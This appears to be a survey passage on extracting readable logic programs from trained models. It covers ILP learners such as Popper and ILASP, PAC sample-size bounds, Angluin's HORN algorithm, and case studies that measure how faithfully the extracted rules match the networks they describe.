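Popper, which Andrew Cropper and Rolf Morel introduced in 2021, also looks for an optimal program, but it learns from complete programs that fail. It generates a program that satisfies all the constraints collected so far, trying small programs before large ones, and tests it on the examples. If the program fails, Popper turns the failure into new constraints and generates another.

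The constraints depend on the kind of failure. In the loan example, `approve :- income.` approves an applicant with an income and a debt, whom the network refuses. The program is too general. Adding rules can only make it approve more people, so every program that contains this rule is wrong too. That single test eliminates half of the program space, or 67 million programs. A program such as `approve :- income, guarantor, debt.` fails in the other direction, because it misses approvals. It is too specific, and adding conditions to its rule can't help, so Popper discards all the more specific versions. (For this to work with `not debt`, the user can supply the absence of a debt as a predicate of its own.)

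If some program in the space fits every example, Popper finds a smallest one. The search time depends mainly on that program's size, since Popper must first eliminate everything smaller, and on how much each failure rules out. A failure rules out a great deal when the program is short and general but very little when it is long and specific, so Popper is poorly suited to a network that needs many detailed rules.

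Several successors reduce the search or no longer require a perfect fit. Combo (2023) learns small programs that each cover some of the positive examples, then searches for the best combination. MaxSynth (2024) accepts imperfect programs and minimises program size plus the number of wrong answers, which is ILASP's objective with every penalty set to 1.

Three methods from 2025 discard candidates before Popper tests them. In *Efficient Rule Induction by Ignoring Pointless Rules*, Cropper and Cerna remove rules with a redundant condition, or with a condition that excludes no negative example. *Honey, I Shrunk the Hypothesis Space*, by Cropper, Gouveia and Cerna, removes rules using only the background knowledge, not the examples. For instance, if no number in the background knowledge is both odd and even, the method removes rules that require a number to be both. In *Symmetry Breaking for Inductive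 Logic Programming*, Cropper, Cerna and Järvisalo remove duplicate rules that differ only in the names of their variables. All three methods preserve the guarantee of finding an optimal program, because they leave at least one in the space.

Popper's pruning doesn't carry over to weak constraints. It relies on the fact that a larger set of rules never approves fewer applicants, and rankings have no such property. A theory that only penalises stewing wrongly leaves recipes B and C tied. Adding a reward for vegetables on a lower level corrects this and keeps B ahead of A. If Popper's rule for programs that are too general applied here, the failure of the first theory would have eliminated the correct one.

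## What theory says about how many answers are needed

A program can match the network on every labelled input and still disagree with it on the rest. How much it can disagree depends on how many inputs the network labelled. Learning a program takes many more labelled inputs than checking one, because the inputs used for learning have to rule out every bad program the learner might otherwise pick, possibly from $10^{15}$ candidates, whereas checking only requires measuring how often one program agrees with the network.

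### Enough examples to learn from

Suppose someone draws inputs independently from a fixed distribution, and at least one program in the program space matches the network exactly. Call a program bad if it disagrees with the network on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs from that distribution. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) derives how many inputs it takes to rule out all the bad programs.

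A bad program agrees with the network on one random input with probability at most $1-\varepsilon$, and on $m$ of them with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m \le e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Write $|\mathcal{H}|$ for the number of programs in the space (unlike $|H|$, which was the length of one program). The chance that some bad program survives all $m$ inputs is no greater than the sum of the separate chances, so it is at most $|\mathcal{H}|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. To keep this below a chosen risk $\delta$, it is enough that

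$$m \ge \frac{\ln|\mathcal{H}| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

With that many inputs, there is a probability of at least $1-\delta$ that every program that fits the sample disagrees with the network on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new inputs. The learner can therefore return any of these programs.

The recipe task has about $1.5\times10^{15}$ theories with at most five constraints. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives $(34.9 + 3.0)/0.1$, or about 380 comparisons. If a theory disagrees with the network on more than 10% of comparisons, the probability that it agrees on all of 380 random ones is below $4.1\times10^{-18}$. Even if all $1.5\times10^{15}$ theories were this inaccurate, the chance that any of them would agree on all 380 is less than 1%.

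If no program matches the network exactly, a single disagreement no longer disqualifies a program, because the best one disagrees sometimes too. The learner has to compare rates of disagreement, and rates take more data to estimate. For any one program, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the rate in the sample is off by more than $\varepsilon$ to $2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. Summing over all programs, as the lecture slides *Learning via Uniform Convergence* do, gives

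$$m \ge \frac{\ln|\mathcal{H}| + \ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2},$$

or about 1,930 comparisons for the recipe task. Every theory's fidelity on the sample is then within 10 percentage points of its true fidelity. The theory with the best score on the sample can still be up to 20 points worse than the best theory available, since the first may look 10 points too good and the second 10 points too bad. Reducing that gap to 10 points takes about 7,700 comparisons.

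ILASP also counts a theory's length, but a theory of five constraints has at most ten conditions. With a penalty of 1 per comparison, length can therefore outweigh at most ten disagreements, or about half a percentage point in a sample of 1,930.

The table shows the number of inputs for several program spaces, with the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$.

| Programs to choose from | If one matches exactly | If none does |
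|---|---|---|
| One program, fixed in advance | 30 | 185 |
| Loan example: 134 million | 218 | 1,121 |
| Recipes, up to five constraints: 1.5 × 10¹⁵ | 380 | 1,932 |
| Recipes, ILASP's default length limit: 10²⁹ | about 700 | about 3,500 |
| Recipes, no limit: 10⁸⁴⁶ | about 19,500 | about 97,600 |

The number of comparisons needed depends only on the logarithm of the number of programs. Leaving out the useless constraints made the recipe space thirty times smaller, which could matter a lot to a search, but it removes only 34 of the 380 comparisons.

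### Why fewer may do

These numbers are sufficient but often far larger than necessary. In the loan example, the first formula gives 218 labelled applicants, although only eight different applicants exist. If all eight are equally likely, 38 random draws include all of them with 95% probability, and any program that fits them is then exact.

Part of the excess comes from counting programs separately even when they give the same labels. The 134 million loan programs can label the eight applicants in only 256 ways. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point out that learnability depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the programs can label in every possible way, and not on whether the number of programs is finite. The VC dimension of the loan programs is 8, whereas the size of the space would allow 27. The excess also arises because the formulas have to hold for the worst possible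 network and distribution, and because they add up each bad program's chance of surviving, which overstates the risk when several survive the same samples.

A short theory also needs fewer comparisons. Only 2,810 recipe theories have a single constraint. If ILASP returns one of these and it fits every comparison, 128 comparisons are enough for the same guarantee, even after dividing the 5% risk equally among the six possible sizes (zero to five constraints).

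The formulas give only weak guarantees for small samples. Even if some theory of up to five constraints matched the network exactly, 45 independent comparisons would guarantee only that disagreement is below about 84%, and 190 that it is below about 20%. The comparisons may also not be independent. Ten recipes form 45 pairs, but each recipe appears in nine of them, so one unusual recipe affects a fifth of the sample. A theory learned from so few recipes may still be faithful, but checking this requires testing it on new recipes.

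### Checking a finished program

If the program is fixed before anyone draws the test inputs, $|\mathcal{H}|$ is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the first row of the table applies. Thirty agreements in a row are enough to conclude, at 95% confidence, that the program disagrees with the network on at most 10% of inputs. Estimating fidelity, whatever its value, to within 10 points takes 185 inputs. The recipe row requires about 1,700 more because the program was chosen by a search.

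Once the test is done, a confidence interval uses the observed score and is usually narrower than Hoeffding's inequality suggests. Suppose a program agrees with the network on 90 of 100 fresh inputs. With $\hat p = 0.9$ and $n = 100$, the textbook interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}},$$

or 84.1% to 95.9%. Wilson's method, which is more reliable near 100%, gives 82.6% to 94.5%. If one repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true fidelity. So 90 out of 100 is a poor basis for preferring this program to another that scored 86. With 900 agreements in 1,000, Wilson's interval narrows to 88.0% to 91.7%.

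The textbook confidence interval fails for a perfect score, where its width is zero. A program that disagrees with the network on 3% of inputs still passes 100 tests in a row about 5% of the time, so a score of 100 out of 100 only rules out disagreement much above 3%.

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many inputs. In *Probably approximately correct learning of Horn envelopes from queries*, Borchmann, Hanika and Obiedkov (2018) used about 35,000 samples to score learned rules to within one percentage point, with a 0.1% risk of a larger error.

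Using the test inputs to choose the program also increases the number needed. Someone who tests 20 programs on the same inputs and keeps the best is choosing from a space of 20 programs, and needs 335 inputs instead of the 185 needed to test one.

### Choosing the questions

A learner could already have predicted the network's answers to most random inputs, but it can avoid such inputs by choosing its own. Rule extraction of this kind goes back to Craven and Shavlik, who reported in 1994 that learning from queries was more efficient than the usual search for rules.

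Craven's doctoral thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996), connects the approach to learning theory, where a question about one chosen input is called a "membership query".

To extend a branch of its tree, Trepan generates inputs that satisfy all the tests leading there and queries the network on them. It stops extending the branch once the answers establish, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of such inputs get the same answer. By the reasoning above, this takes 59 unanimous answers. On a task of recognising protein-coding DNA, Craven and Shavlik obtained trees with 92.4% fidelity and an average of ten internal nodes. C4.5, a standard learner that used only the training data, grew trees with 155 nodes that were slightly less accurate.

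Trepan is not guaranteed to find a faithful tree efficiently. Craven looked for such a guarantee in the theory of the time and found only partial results. For instance, one algorithm could learn yes/no decision trees efficiently with membership queries, but it output a logical circuit rather than a tree.

### Learning Horn formulas exactly

*Learning Conjunctions of Horn Clauses* (Angluin, Frazier and Pitt, 1992) gives a provably efficient algorithm for exactly recovering one class of rules, Horn formulas. A Horn formula is a set of rules, each with any number of non-negated conditions and at most one conclusion. It accepts an input that breaks none of the rules. A rule with no conclusion means that its conditions can't all hold at once.

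Take a second bank, whose network approves an applicant if

$$\text{income} + \text{guarantor} - 1.6\cdot\text{debt} + 0.5$$

is positive. It approves everyone without a debt, and approves people with a debt only if they have both an income and a guarantor. As a Horn formula this is `debt → income` and `debt → guarantor`, two rules that every approved applicant satisfies.

The algorithm, HORN, uses two kinds of query. With a membership query, it checks whether the target accepts a particular input. With an equivalence query, it proposes a whole formula and receives either "yes" or a counterexample, which is an input on which the formula and the target differ. In the example run below, `→ refuse` marks a rule that has no conclusion.

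| Formula proposed | Counterexample | Response |
|---|---|---|
| no rules | debt and income: refused | store this case and add `debt, income → guarantor` and `debt, income → refuse` |
| both rules | all three: approved | delete `debt, income → refuse` |
| `debt, income → guarantor` | debt and guarantor: refused | query debt alone, which the network refuses; store that case instead and rebuild the rules as `debt → income`, `debt → guarantor` and `debt → refuse` |
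| all three rules | all three: approved | delete `debt → refuse` |
| `debt → income`, `debt → guarantor` | none | stop |

A refused applicant must break at least one rule of the target. The refusal doesn't show which one, so HORN adds every rule the applicant could have broken, using everything true of that applicant as the conditions. Approved applicants later eliminate the wrong rules. The correct ones tend to have too many conditions, and the third step removes the extra ones. The stored case and the new one share only the debt, and the network refuses an applicant who has only a debt, so the income was irrelevant.

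Without this trimming, Angluin and colleagues explain, the learner can collect far more rules than it needs. Suppose the target has a single rule, `a → refuse`, and there are 20 other variables. Each counterexample might contain `a` and a different ten of the 20. A rule built from one of these doesn't rule out any of the others, so the learner could end up with 184,756 rules instead of one. Dropping conditions one at a time for as long as the network keeps refusing doesn't solve the problem, because it can repeatedly produce a rule the learner already has. HORN avoids this by trimming only against new counterexamples. If a new counterexample could trim several stored cases, HORN trims only the first, so that different cases lead to different rules.

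For a target with $r$ rules and $n$ variables, the number of equivalence queries an improved version needs grows at most in proportion to $rn$, and the number of membership queries in proportion to $r^2n$. With ten rules and 20 variables, these products are 200 and 2,000, while the variables have over a million possible combinations of values. No polynomial-time algorithm can identify every Horn formula using only one of the two kinds of query.

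Membership queries can also make learning feasible for relational rules. *On the non-efficient PAC learnability of conjunctive queries* (2022) covers conjunctive queries, which correspond to single relational rules without negation. Under standard complexity assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn them from random examples alone, but one can if it also makes membership queries.

### Replacing the equivalence query

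A network can answer a membership query in one run, but it cannot answer an equivalence query because it accepts only inputs, not formulas. In *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks with Partial Interpretations*, Persia and Ozaki (2022) ran an algorithm related to HORN on a trained network and replaced the equivalence query with a random search. They generated inputs, labelled them with the network, and looked for one that the proposed formula got wrong.

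If the search finds nothing, the learner accepts the formula. Borchmann and colleagues work out how long to search. For the $i$-th equivalence query they draw up to

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(i + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

inputs, rounded up. The number rises with $i$ to keep the risk of wrongly accepting at that step below $\delta/2^i$, so that the risks add up to less than $\delta$ however many steps there are. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the five equivalence queries in the run above would take at most 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 inputs, or 300 in all. (With three yes/no variables one would of course just try all eight.)

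Persia and Ozaki calculate the sample size from the number of distinct Horn formulas, which is roughly $2^{\binom{n}{n/2}}$. For 20 variables and the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, this gives about 1.8 million random inputs, more than the number of possible yes/no combinations. Borchmann and colleagues use a sample-size formula that doesn't depend on the size of the space, because the learner has already settled on a Horn formula when it draws the new inputs, and each search checks just that one.

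HORN with true equivalence queries returns a formula identical to the target. Random search gives a weaker guarantee. The formula probably disagrees with the network on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs, and it can lack rules that rarely make a difference. Borchmann and colleagues tested their version on a table of 101 animals, which takes at least 141 rules to describe exactly. A program answered the queries from the table.

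| Tolerance $\varepsilon$ | Rules found | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24 | 59,852 |
| 0.1% | 38 | 1,016,796 |
| 0.01% | 95 | 53,455,186 |

A small error tolerance means little when the target accepts only a tiny share of all combinations, because a formula that rejects everything is then almost always right on uniformly random inputs. Borchmann and colleagues therefore propose a stricter test, which takes a random set of facts and compares everything that follows from it under the learned rules with everything that follows under the true rules.

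### When the network is outside the language

The proof for HORN assumes that the target is a Horn formula, but the first bank's network doesn't compute one. If a Horn formula accepts two inputs, it also accepts the input that contains only the facts they share. The first bank approves an applicant with only an income and an applicant with only a guarantor. These two share no facts, so a Horn formula that accepted both would also accept an applicant with neither an income nor a guarantor, whom the bank refuses.

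The two banks' networks differ only on that applicant, so the same run works on the first bank's network until the last line of the table, where the applicant with nothing is a new counterexample. HORN removes the debt from its stored case, which leaves the case empty, and replaces both good rules with unconditional ones, such as "every approved applicant has an income". Other approved applicants then refute all of these, leaving no rules. The loop can't end, because no Horn formula matches the network.

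Borchmann and colleagues aim instead for the Horn envelope, the tightest Horn formula that accepts everything the target accepts. For the first bank, the envelope is the second bank's formula, which matches the first bank's decisions on seven of the eight applicants. The researchers' algorithm needs an oracle to check whether an implication holds for every accepted input, and a single run of a network can't establish that. *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Large Language Models* (2023), which addresses the same problem for language models, separates the refusals that the envelope reproduces from those it can't, such as the refusal of the applicant with nothing.

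The envelope can also match the network very poorly. Suppose a network with a single artificial neuron approves applicants who meet at least nine of ten criteria. Intersecting approved cases can produce any combination of criteria, so the envelope accepts all 1,024 combinations. The network accepts only 11 of them, so fidelity on uniformly random inputs is about 1%. Trepan could express the same network with a single test, because its trees allow conditions of the form "at least $m$ of these $n$".

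Random sampling works better when the language is too limited to express the network exactly. The second sample bound still holds, but it only guarantees a program close to the best one in the language. Craven argues that this is the right standard for rule extraction, since a reader may want the most faithful tree with at most five nodes rather than a perfect tree of any size. Such a tree is hard to compute, but Craven cites an algorithm for trees with two levels of tests as one of the few positive results.

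A richer language would cover more networks, but HORN soon loses its efficiency as the language grows. Angluin and colleagues prove that if rules may have two alternative conclusions, learning with membership queries becomes as hard as learning arbitrary formulas in conjunctive normal form. They also cite cryptographic evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm learns all Boolean formulas, even with membership queries. A network can compute any Boolean formula, so probably no efficient method can extract an exact description from every network.

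### Which inputs the guarantee covers

These guarantees apply only to the distribution that supplied the random inputs, because fidelity can change with the distribution even when the program and the network stay the same. For example, the two-rule program for the first bank wrongly refuses applicants who have an income, a guarantor and a debt. Its fidelity is 87.5% if all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, 98% if the wrongly refused kind makes up 2% of applicants, and 60% if it makes up 40%.

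If half of the generated inputs never occur in training or in use, an overall disagreement of 10% between the program and the network could mean 20% on realistic inputs. If nine tenths never occur, the program could disagree with the network on every realistic input and still agree with it on 90% of the generated ones.

Craven tested the effect of the sampling method on six classification tasks. When Trepan drew inputs uniformly instead of matching each feature's distribution in the training data, its fidelity to the network on real test cases was considerably worse on three of the tasks. On one task with strong dependencies between features, however, Trepan did considerably better when it used only the training inputs, because the inputs it generated by matching each feature separately were misleading.

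A change of distribution doesn't always reduce fidelity. Craven also extracted a tree from a network that controlled elevators and had been trained only on passengers travelling down. The tree had just four internal nodes and chose the same action as the network in 89.4% of situations with that traffic. Agreement was 90.8% when upward traffic was added and 91.9% with twice as much upward traffic. For the original traffic, most disagreements occurred where the network rated stopping and continuing almost equally. The sample bounds did not predict this stability, and Craven could establish it only by testing the tree under each kind of traffic.

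Craven notes that the guarantees of learning theory require inputs from the real distribution, but that these inputs don't need labels. Unlabelled DNA sequences, for example, are plentiful. So even if a learner chooses or generates its own inputs, researchers can often measure its program's fidelity on a random sample of real inputs.

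## Demonstrations on networks whose rules are known

For most trained networks, a learned program can be compared only with the network itself. In some experiments, researchers first wrote a set of rules and then trained or built a network to follow them, so they can also compare the program with those rules. If the program and the rules differ, the researchers can find out whether the network failed to learn a rule or the extraction failed to recover it.

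These experiments can prove that recovery is possible, but not that it works on large networks or on networks whose rules nobody knows. Whoever writes the rules guarantees that a suitable program exists in the chosen vocabulary. For an ordinary network, there may be no such program.

### A traffic-light controller

Paçacı, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *Why did you do that?*, taught a network when a car should stop at a traffic light. The network has two hidden layers of 11 nodes. Its four inputs are an on/off value for each of the three lights and the distance to them, where 1 means 100 metres. The training data followed these rules:

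- At red, stop if the light is less than 60 metres away.
- At amber, stop if it is between 10 and 80 metres away. (Any closer is too late to brake.)
- At green, go.

The researchers generated 50,000 cases, trained on 45,000 and tested on the rest. They added 2% noise to the labels to show that the method works with imperfect data, which their rule learner can't handle alone. Accuracy was above 96% in all ten training runs and reached 99.7%. No network could be expected to reach 99.7% if 2% of the test labels were wrong, so the noise either changed fewer than 2% of the labels or was absent from the test set. They kept a network with 99% accuracy.

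Their method, RICE, begins by sweeping through the inputs. For each light, they ran the network at all 101 distances from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, which took 303 queries. They kept the two ends of each sweep and the neighbouring points where the output flips. That left twelve observations:

| Light | Distance and output |
|---|---|
| Red | 0.00 stop, 0.59 stop, 0.60 go, 1.00 go |
| Amber | 0.00 go, 0.08 go, 0.09 stop, 0.78 stop, 0.79 go, 1.00 go |
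| Green | 0.00 go, 1.00 go |

The network learned slightly different amber rules from the ones it was taught. It stops at 9 metres, where it should go, and goes at 79 metres, where it should stop. A faithful program must reproduce both mistakes, so a program with the taught limits of 0.10 and 0.80 would be more accurate but less faithful.

A sweep like this is practical only with very few numeric inputs. A second numeric input would raise the number of queries from 303 to about 30,600, and a third to about 3.1 million. Paçacı and colleagues suggest a logarithmic search instead, which could locate the red boundary in about seven queries by repeatedly halving the interval. At amber, however, the network outputs "go" at both ends of the range, so a search that only halves intervals whose ends differ would miss the whole stopping zone.

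The next step is to find a program that fits the observations. The rule learner, CNPInduce, runs an interpreter backwards, from known inputs and outputs to programs that would produce them. The full task was beyond it, although a short solution exists:

```
go :- green.
go :- red, distance >= 0.60.
go :- amber, distance < 0.09.
go :- amber, distance >= 0.79.
```

These four rules can be written by hand from the twelve observations and match the network at all 303 points, so the search was the bottleneck. Paçacı and colleagues reduced the task to the four red-light observations, from which CNPInduce had to learn only one threshold. It found a correct program, which outputs 0 (stop) if the distance is below 0.6 and 1 (go) otherwise.

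They then translated the program into English and into logical clauses for human readers, but both translations are wrong. The English version assigns 1 when the distance is below 0.6 and 0 otherwise, which is the reverse of what the program does. The logical clauses have the same reversal and also test the red light's value instead of the distance. That value is always 1 at red, so the "below 0.6" clause never applies and the other clause always outputs "stop".

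| Version | Behaviour at red | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|
| Program found | stop below 0.6, otherwise go | 101 of 101 |
| Logical clauses | always stop | 60 of 101 |
| English | go below 0.6, otherwise stop | 0 of 101 |

Someone who read only the English version would conclude that the car drives through red lights at close range and stops for distant ones. Fidelity measurements should therefore use the version people will read, or at least one from which software generates that text. Paçacı and colleagues propose comparing the program with the network on random inputs but do not report doing so. Such a test on the logical clauses would have revealed the mistake.

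CNPInduce failed to identify a program for networks with less than 90% accuracy. A less accurate network probably flips more often, which gives the learner more observations to fit. A learner that can leave some observations uncovered, such as ILASP, might do better.

### Networks built from logic programs

One can also build a network directly from a logic program. Lehmann, Bader and Hitzler, in *Extracting Reduced Logic Programs from Artificial Neural Networks*, describe a network with an input unit and an output unit for each fact, and a hidden unit for each rule. For the rule `approve :- income, not debt.`, the hidden unit has a weight of 1 from `income` and −1 from `debt`. Its threshold is 0.5, so it switches on only if the applicant has an income and no debt. The output unit for `approve` switches on if the hidden unit for any `approve` rule is on.

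Such a network computes the program's immediate consequence operator, which takes a set of facts and returns the conclusion of every rule whose conditions hold in that set. The operator applies the rules only once, so with the rules `q :- p.` and `r :- q.`, the input `p` gives `q`, and deriving `r` takes a second run.

Lehmann (2005), in *Extracting Logic Programs from Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether five ILP systems could recover a program from its operator. The tests didn't need a network, since a function that computes the operator gives the same answers. Lehmann used only positive examples, because treating missing outputs as negative examples can rule out the correct program. In the example above, this would happen with `r`, which follows from `p` but is missing from the output for `p`.

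One of the targets was

```
k :- s, p.
k :- f, g, e.
k :- z, p.
```

CProgol, a version of Progol, learned the rules `k :- p.` and `k :- e.` from eleven positive examples. Every positive example contains `p` or `e`, so further positive examples could not have refuted these rules. The learned program agrees with the target on 45 of the 64 possible inputs, or 70%. A program with no rules would agree with the target on 55%.

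Negative examples would have been safe here. `k` is never a condition of another rule, so nothing can follow indirectly, and any input that doesn't produce `k` is a valid negative example. The input `p` alone would have eliminated `k :- p.` Negative examples are also safe for any other network whose outputs are not also inputs, such as the loan network, so this failure is not evidence against using ILP on classifiers.

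The systems did better on addition, which Lehmann defined with two rules. In these rules, `s(B)` means the number after B, and `add(A, B, C)` means that A plus B is C.

```
add(A, 0, A).
add(A, s(B), s(C)) :- add(A, B, C).
```

CProgol recovered both rules exactly from twelve sums. It had help, since the language bias already specified most of the form of each rule. Aleph learned six rules from the same sums, and Lehmann counted this as a failure because they were not the desired ones. But Aleph's program is correct. It contains the first rule above and this one:

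```
add(A, s(B), s(C)) :- add(B, A, C).
```

The two numbers have swapped places in the condition, which doesn't change the sum. Each use of the rule reduces the total by one until the second number is 0, so these two rules can compute any sum. The other four rules are true but redundant. Aleph's program is harder to read than the original, but it gives the same answers.

None of the other three systems produced a usable result. FOIL needed a complete list of positive examples over a finite domain, and Golem found no general rules for addition. FFOIL, a variant of FOIL for functions, completed no relevant test. All five systems are older than ILASP and Popper, so the comparison is a poor guide to what current systems can do.

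Lehmann wrote a dedicated algorithm for rules without variables or `not`. It runs the network on every possible input, starting with those that contain the fewest facts. Whenever the network outputs a conclusion that the existing rules don't derive from that input, the algorithm adds a rule with all the input's facts as its conditions. On the target above, it would add `k :- s, p.` and `k :- z, p.` from the inputs with two facts, and `k :- f, g, e.` from those with three. Every other input that produces `k` contains one of these combinations, so the algorithm would return the original program.

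Testing every combination of facts takes 64 queries for six facts but more than a million for 20. If we know that no rule has more than three conditions, the algorithm can stop after the inputs with three facts, which reduces the number of queries for 20 facts to 1,351.

Lehmann also proved that the resulting program is the only one without redundant rules or conditions that computes the operator. Suppose there were two such programs, and the first had a rule that the second lacked. Given only that rule's conditions as input, the second program must reach the same conclusion, so it must have a rule for that conclusion with only some of those conditions. Given this smaller set as input, the first program must also reach the conclusion, so it must have a rule that needs no conditions outside the set. That rule makes the original one redundant, which contradicts the assumption.

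Exact extraction therefore recovers the original rules if they contain no redundancy and no `not`. Once `not` is allowed, several programs can be equally short. Lehmann and colleagues give a pair of programs that, with the facts renamed, both contain the rules

```
approve :- not a, not b.
approve :- a, b.
```

One program adds `approve :- not a, c.` and the other adds `approve :- b, c.` The two programs give the same answer for every input, and no shorter program gives those same answers. If a researcher taught a network one of these programs and the learner returned the other, the extraction would still be perfect.

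Background knowledge has a similar effect. *Rule Extraction From Artificial Neural Networks Under Background Knowledge* (Labaf, 2017) gives an example in which ripe apples and ripe bananas can be harvested. If the learner knows that both are fruit, one rule about ripe fruit can replace two rules, but the solution is no longer guaranteed to be unique. A correct program can therefore look wrong when it is compared with the taught rules line by line, a problem avoided by comparing their answers instead.

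The proof also requires that adding a fact never removes a conclusion. Lehmann points out that training can destroy this property. The first bank's loan network lacks it, so the algorithm would return `approve :- income.` and `approve :- guarantor.`, which wrongly approve two of the eight applicants.

### Rules from patient records

Persia and Ozaki extracted Horn rules from a network with 204 inputs, which is too many to test every combination of their values. They began with the records of 165 people with liver cancer. Each record has 49 features, but about 10% of the values are missing, and only eight records are complete.

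To turn the records into rules, the researchers divided each numeric feature into low, middle and high ranges. With the yes/no features and survival after one year, this made 102 variables. Horn rules can't have negated conditions, so they doubled the variables by adding an opposite for each, such as "not obese". Each patient's known values then became one rule, for example that somebody with medium haemoglobin, no obesity and many other properties survives.

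The network learned to recognise whether a partial record is compatible with these rules, rather than to predict survival. Each variable in a partial record is true, false or unknown, and the record is compatible if the unknown values can be filled in without breaking a rule. The training and validation data came from 200 compatible and 200 incompatible records. After trying 4,080 combinations of layer sizes and learning rates, the researchers chose a network with five hidden layers and 96.1% accuracy.

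With 204 variables, a sample size based on the number of Horn formulas would be too large to use. Persia and Ozaki instead used a formula that gives a smaller sample, about $71{,}000/\varepsilon$ records, for each random search that replaces an equivalence query. They stopped the algorithm after 100 searches. They then compared the taught rules, the network and the extracted rules on a new random sample.

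| Pair compared | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Taught rules and network | 6.0% |
| Network and extracted rules | 5.8% |
| Taught rules and extracted rules | 9.2% |

The extracted rules therefore had a fidelity of 94.2%. The three figures also show how often these rules copied the network's mistakes. There are only two possible answers, so whenever the three disagree, exactly one differs from the other two. The percentages imply that this was the taught rules on 4.7% of records, the extracted rules on 4.5% and the network on 1.3%. The network therefore departed from the taught rules on 6.0% of records, and the extracted rules gave the network's answer on about four fifths of these (4.7% of all records). This is good evidence that the extracted rules describe this particular network and not just the rules behind its training data.

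The 94.2% is harder to interpret. Most random records are compatible with the taught rules, and the network rejected relatively few. A program with no rules accepts everything, so it might also have agreed with the network on most of the sample. Persia and Ozaki do not report the share that the network rejected, so readers cannot calculate this baseline.

Only 20 of the taught rules, which were made from the 165 patient records, reappeared in the program in their original form. The program also contained rules that follow from the taught ones. The recovered rules had about 40 conditions each, which makes them hard to read. Short rules may not have been available, since each taught rule described one patient.

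The extraction took about 60 hours on a desktop processor. An incremental decision tree, trained on the network's outputs, took about 120 hours. Persia and Ozaki conclude that their method is twice as fast, but they stopped it after 100 searches, whereas the tree's training continued until it classified a whole sample correctly. The tree was also slightly closer to the rules the network was taught, with 8.4% disagreement. They did not compare the tree with the network itself, and its disagreement there could be anywhere from 2.4% to 14.4%, so it is unclear which surrogate was more faithful.

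### Spatial relations in images

The inputs in the previous experiments already had names that rules could use, but an image's pixels must first be turned into predicates. Rabold, Siebers and Schmid combined LIME with Aleph in *Explaining Black-Box Classifiers with ILP* (2018), but defined the visual concepts by hand. Rabold, Deininger and colleagues extracted these concepts automatically in *Enriching Visual with Verbal Explanations for Relational Concepts* (2019), from simple images of coloured squares on a grid.

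Their method explains the network's output for one image by first using LIME to choose the few grid cells that matter most. It records the colour of each cell and the spatial relations between them, such as "left of" or "directly on". For each relation, it then swaps the two related cells and runs the network on the new image. If the network's estimate for the concept is at least 0.8, the new image becomes a positive example; otherwise it becomes a negative one. Aleph learns a rule from these examples.

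Swapping is easy because all the cells have the same size and shape. Rabold and colleagues note that it would be harder in photographs, where objects have irregular outlines.

In the first experiment, the researchers trained a network to recognise images with a green square to the left of a blue one. It reached 93.5% accuracy on validation images. Aleph recovered the taught relation from both positive images they tried, although the two rules had different structures. For one of these images, Aleph used seven examples. LIME had selected three cells, which allow only three possible swaps, so these examples came from at most four different images. Aleph's reported accuracy of 100% was measured on the examples it learned from, and the researchers did not test the rule on other images.

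The second concept was a tower with a blue square at the bottom and a cyan and a green square above it, in either order. The network's validation accuracy was 98.7%, but neither rule that Aleph learned was complete. With three cells selected, it learned that the cyan square must be on another square. With four, including one from the background, it learned that cyan must be above blue.

For the first rule, Rabold and colleagues report five positive and six negative examples and an accuracy of 81.8% (nine out of eleven). These numbers fit a tower with blue at the bottom, cyan in the middle and green on top. Each pair of neighbouring squares is related in four ways (above, below, directly on and directly under), and the outer two squares are related in two. This gives ten swaps but only three different images. The table lists every way to stack the squares.

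| Stack, from bottom to top | Taught concept | Cyan on another square | Cyan above blue | Reached by the swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue, cyan, green | tower | tower | tower | original |
| blue, green, cyan | tower | tower | tower | yes |
| cyan, blue, green | no | no | no | yes |
| green, cyan, blue | no | tower | no | yes |
| green, blue, cyan | no | tower | tower | no |
| cyan, green, blue | no | no | no | no |

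The first rule is wrong about the stack with green at the bottom and blue on top. This image appears twice among the eleven examples, which accounts for both errors. The second rule is correct for all four stacks the network received. Its only mistake is on the stack with green at the bottom and cyan on top, which takes two swaps to produce from the original tower. If the network rejects this stack, as the taught concept requires, one extra query on it would have ruled out the second rule too.

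## Fidelity measured on benchmark data

For most datasets nobody knows the right rules, so researchers can measure only a program's fidelity to the model and its accuracy on the labels. Several studies don't clearly distinguish the two, but readers can often use their tables to work out which fidelity values were possible.

### Boosted trees and support vector machines

Most work that applies the FOLD family of learners to tabular data explains models other than neural networks. In *Induction of Non-Monotonic Logic Programs to Explain Boosted Tree Models Using LIME*, Shakerin and Gupta (2019) tested their LIME-FOLD algorithm on XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. They labelled every row of a dataset with XGBoost's output and ran LIME on each row. They kept only the features that LIME listed as important for that row and gave the resulting facts to FOLD. This filtering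 is meant to keep FOLD's greedy search away from features that separate the examples only by chance.

On ten datasets from the UCI repository, a standard public collection, LIME-FOLD's programs had an average accuracy of 0.90. Aleph averaged 0.84 on the original data and 0.87 on the data filtered by LIME. These are the means of the ten scores; the printed averages for LIME-FOLD and for Aleph on the original data are about 0.01 higher. LIME-FOLD also needed fewer rules than Aleph on eight of the ten datasets. For the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, *Induction of Non-monotonic Logic Programs To Explain Statistical Learning Models* (Shakerin, 2019) reports six rules from LIME-FOLD and nearly 130 from Aleph.

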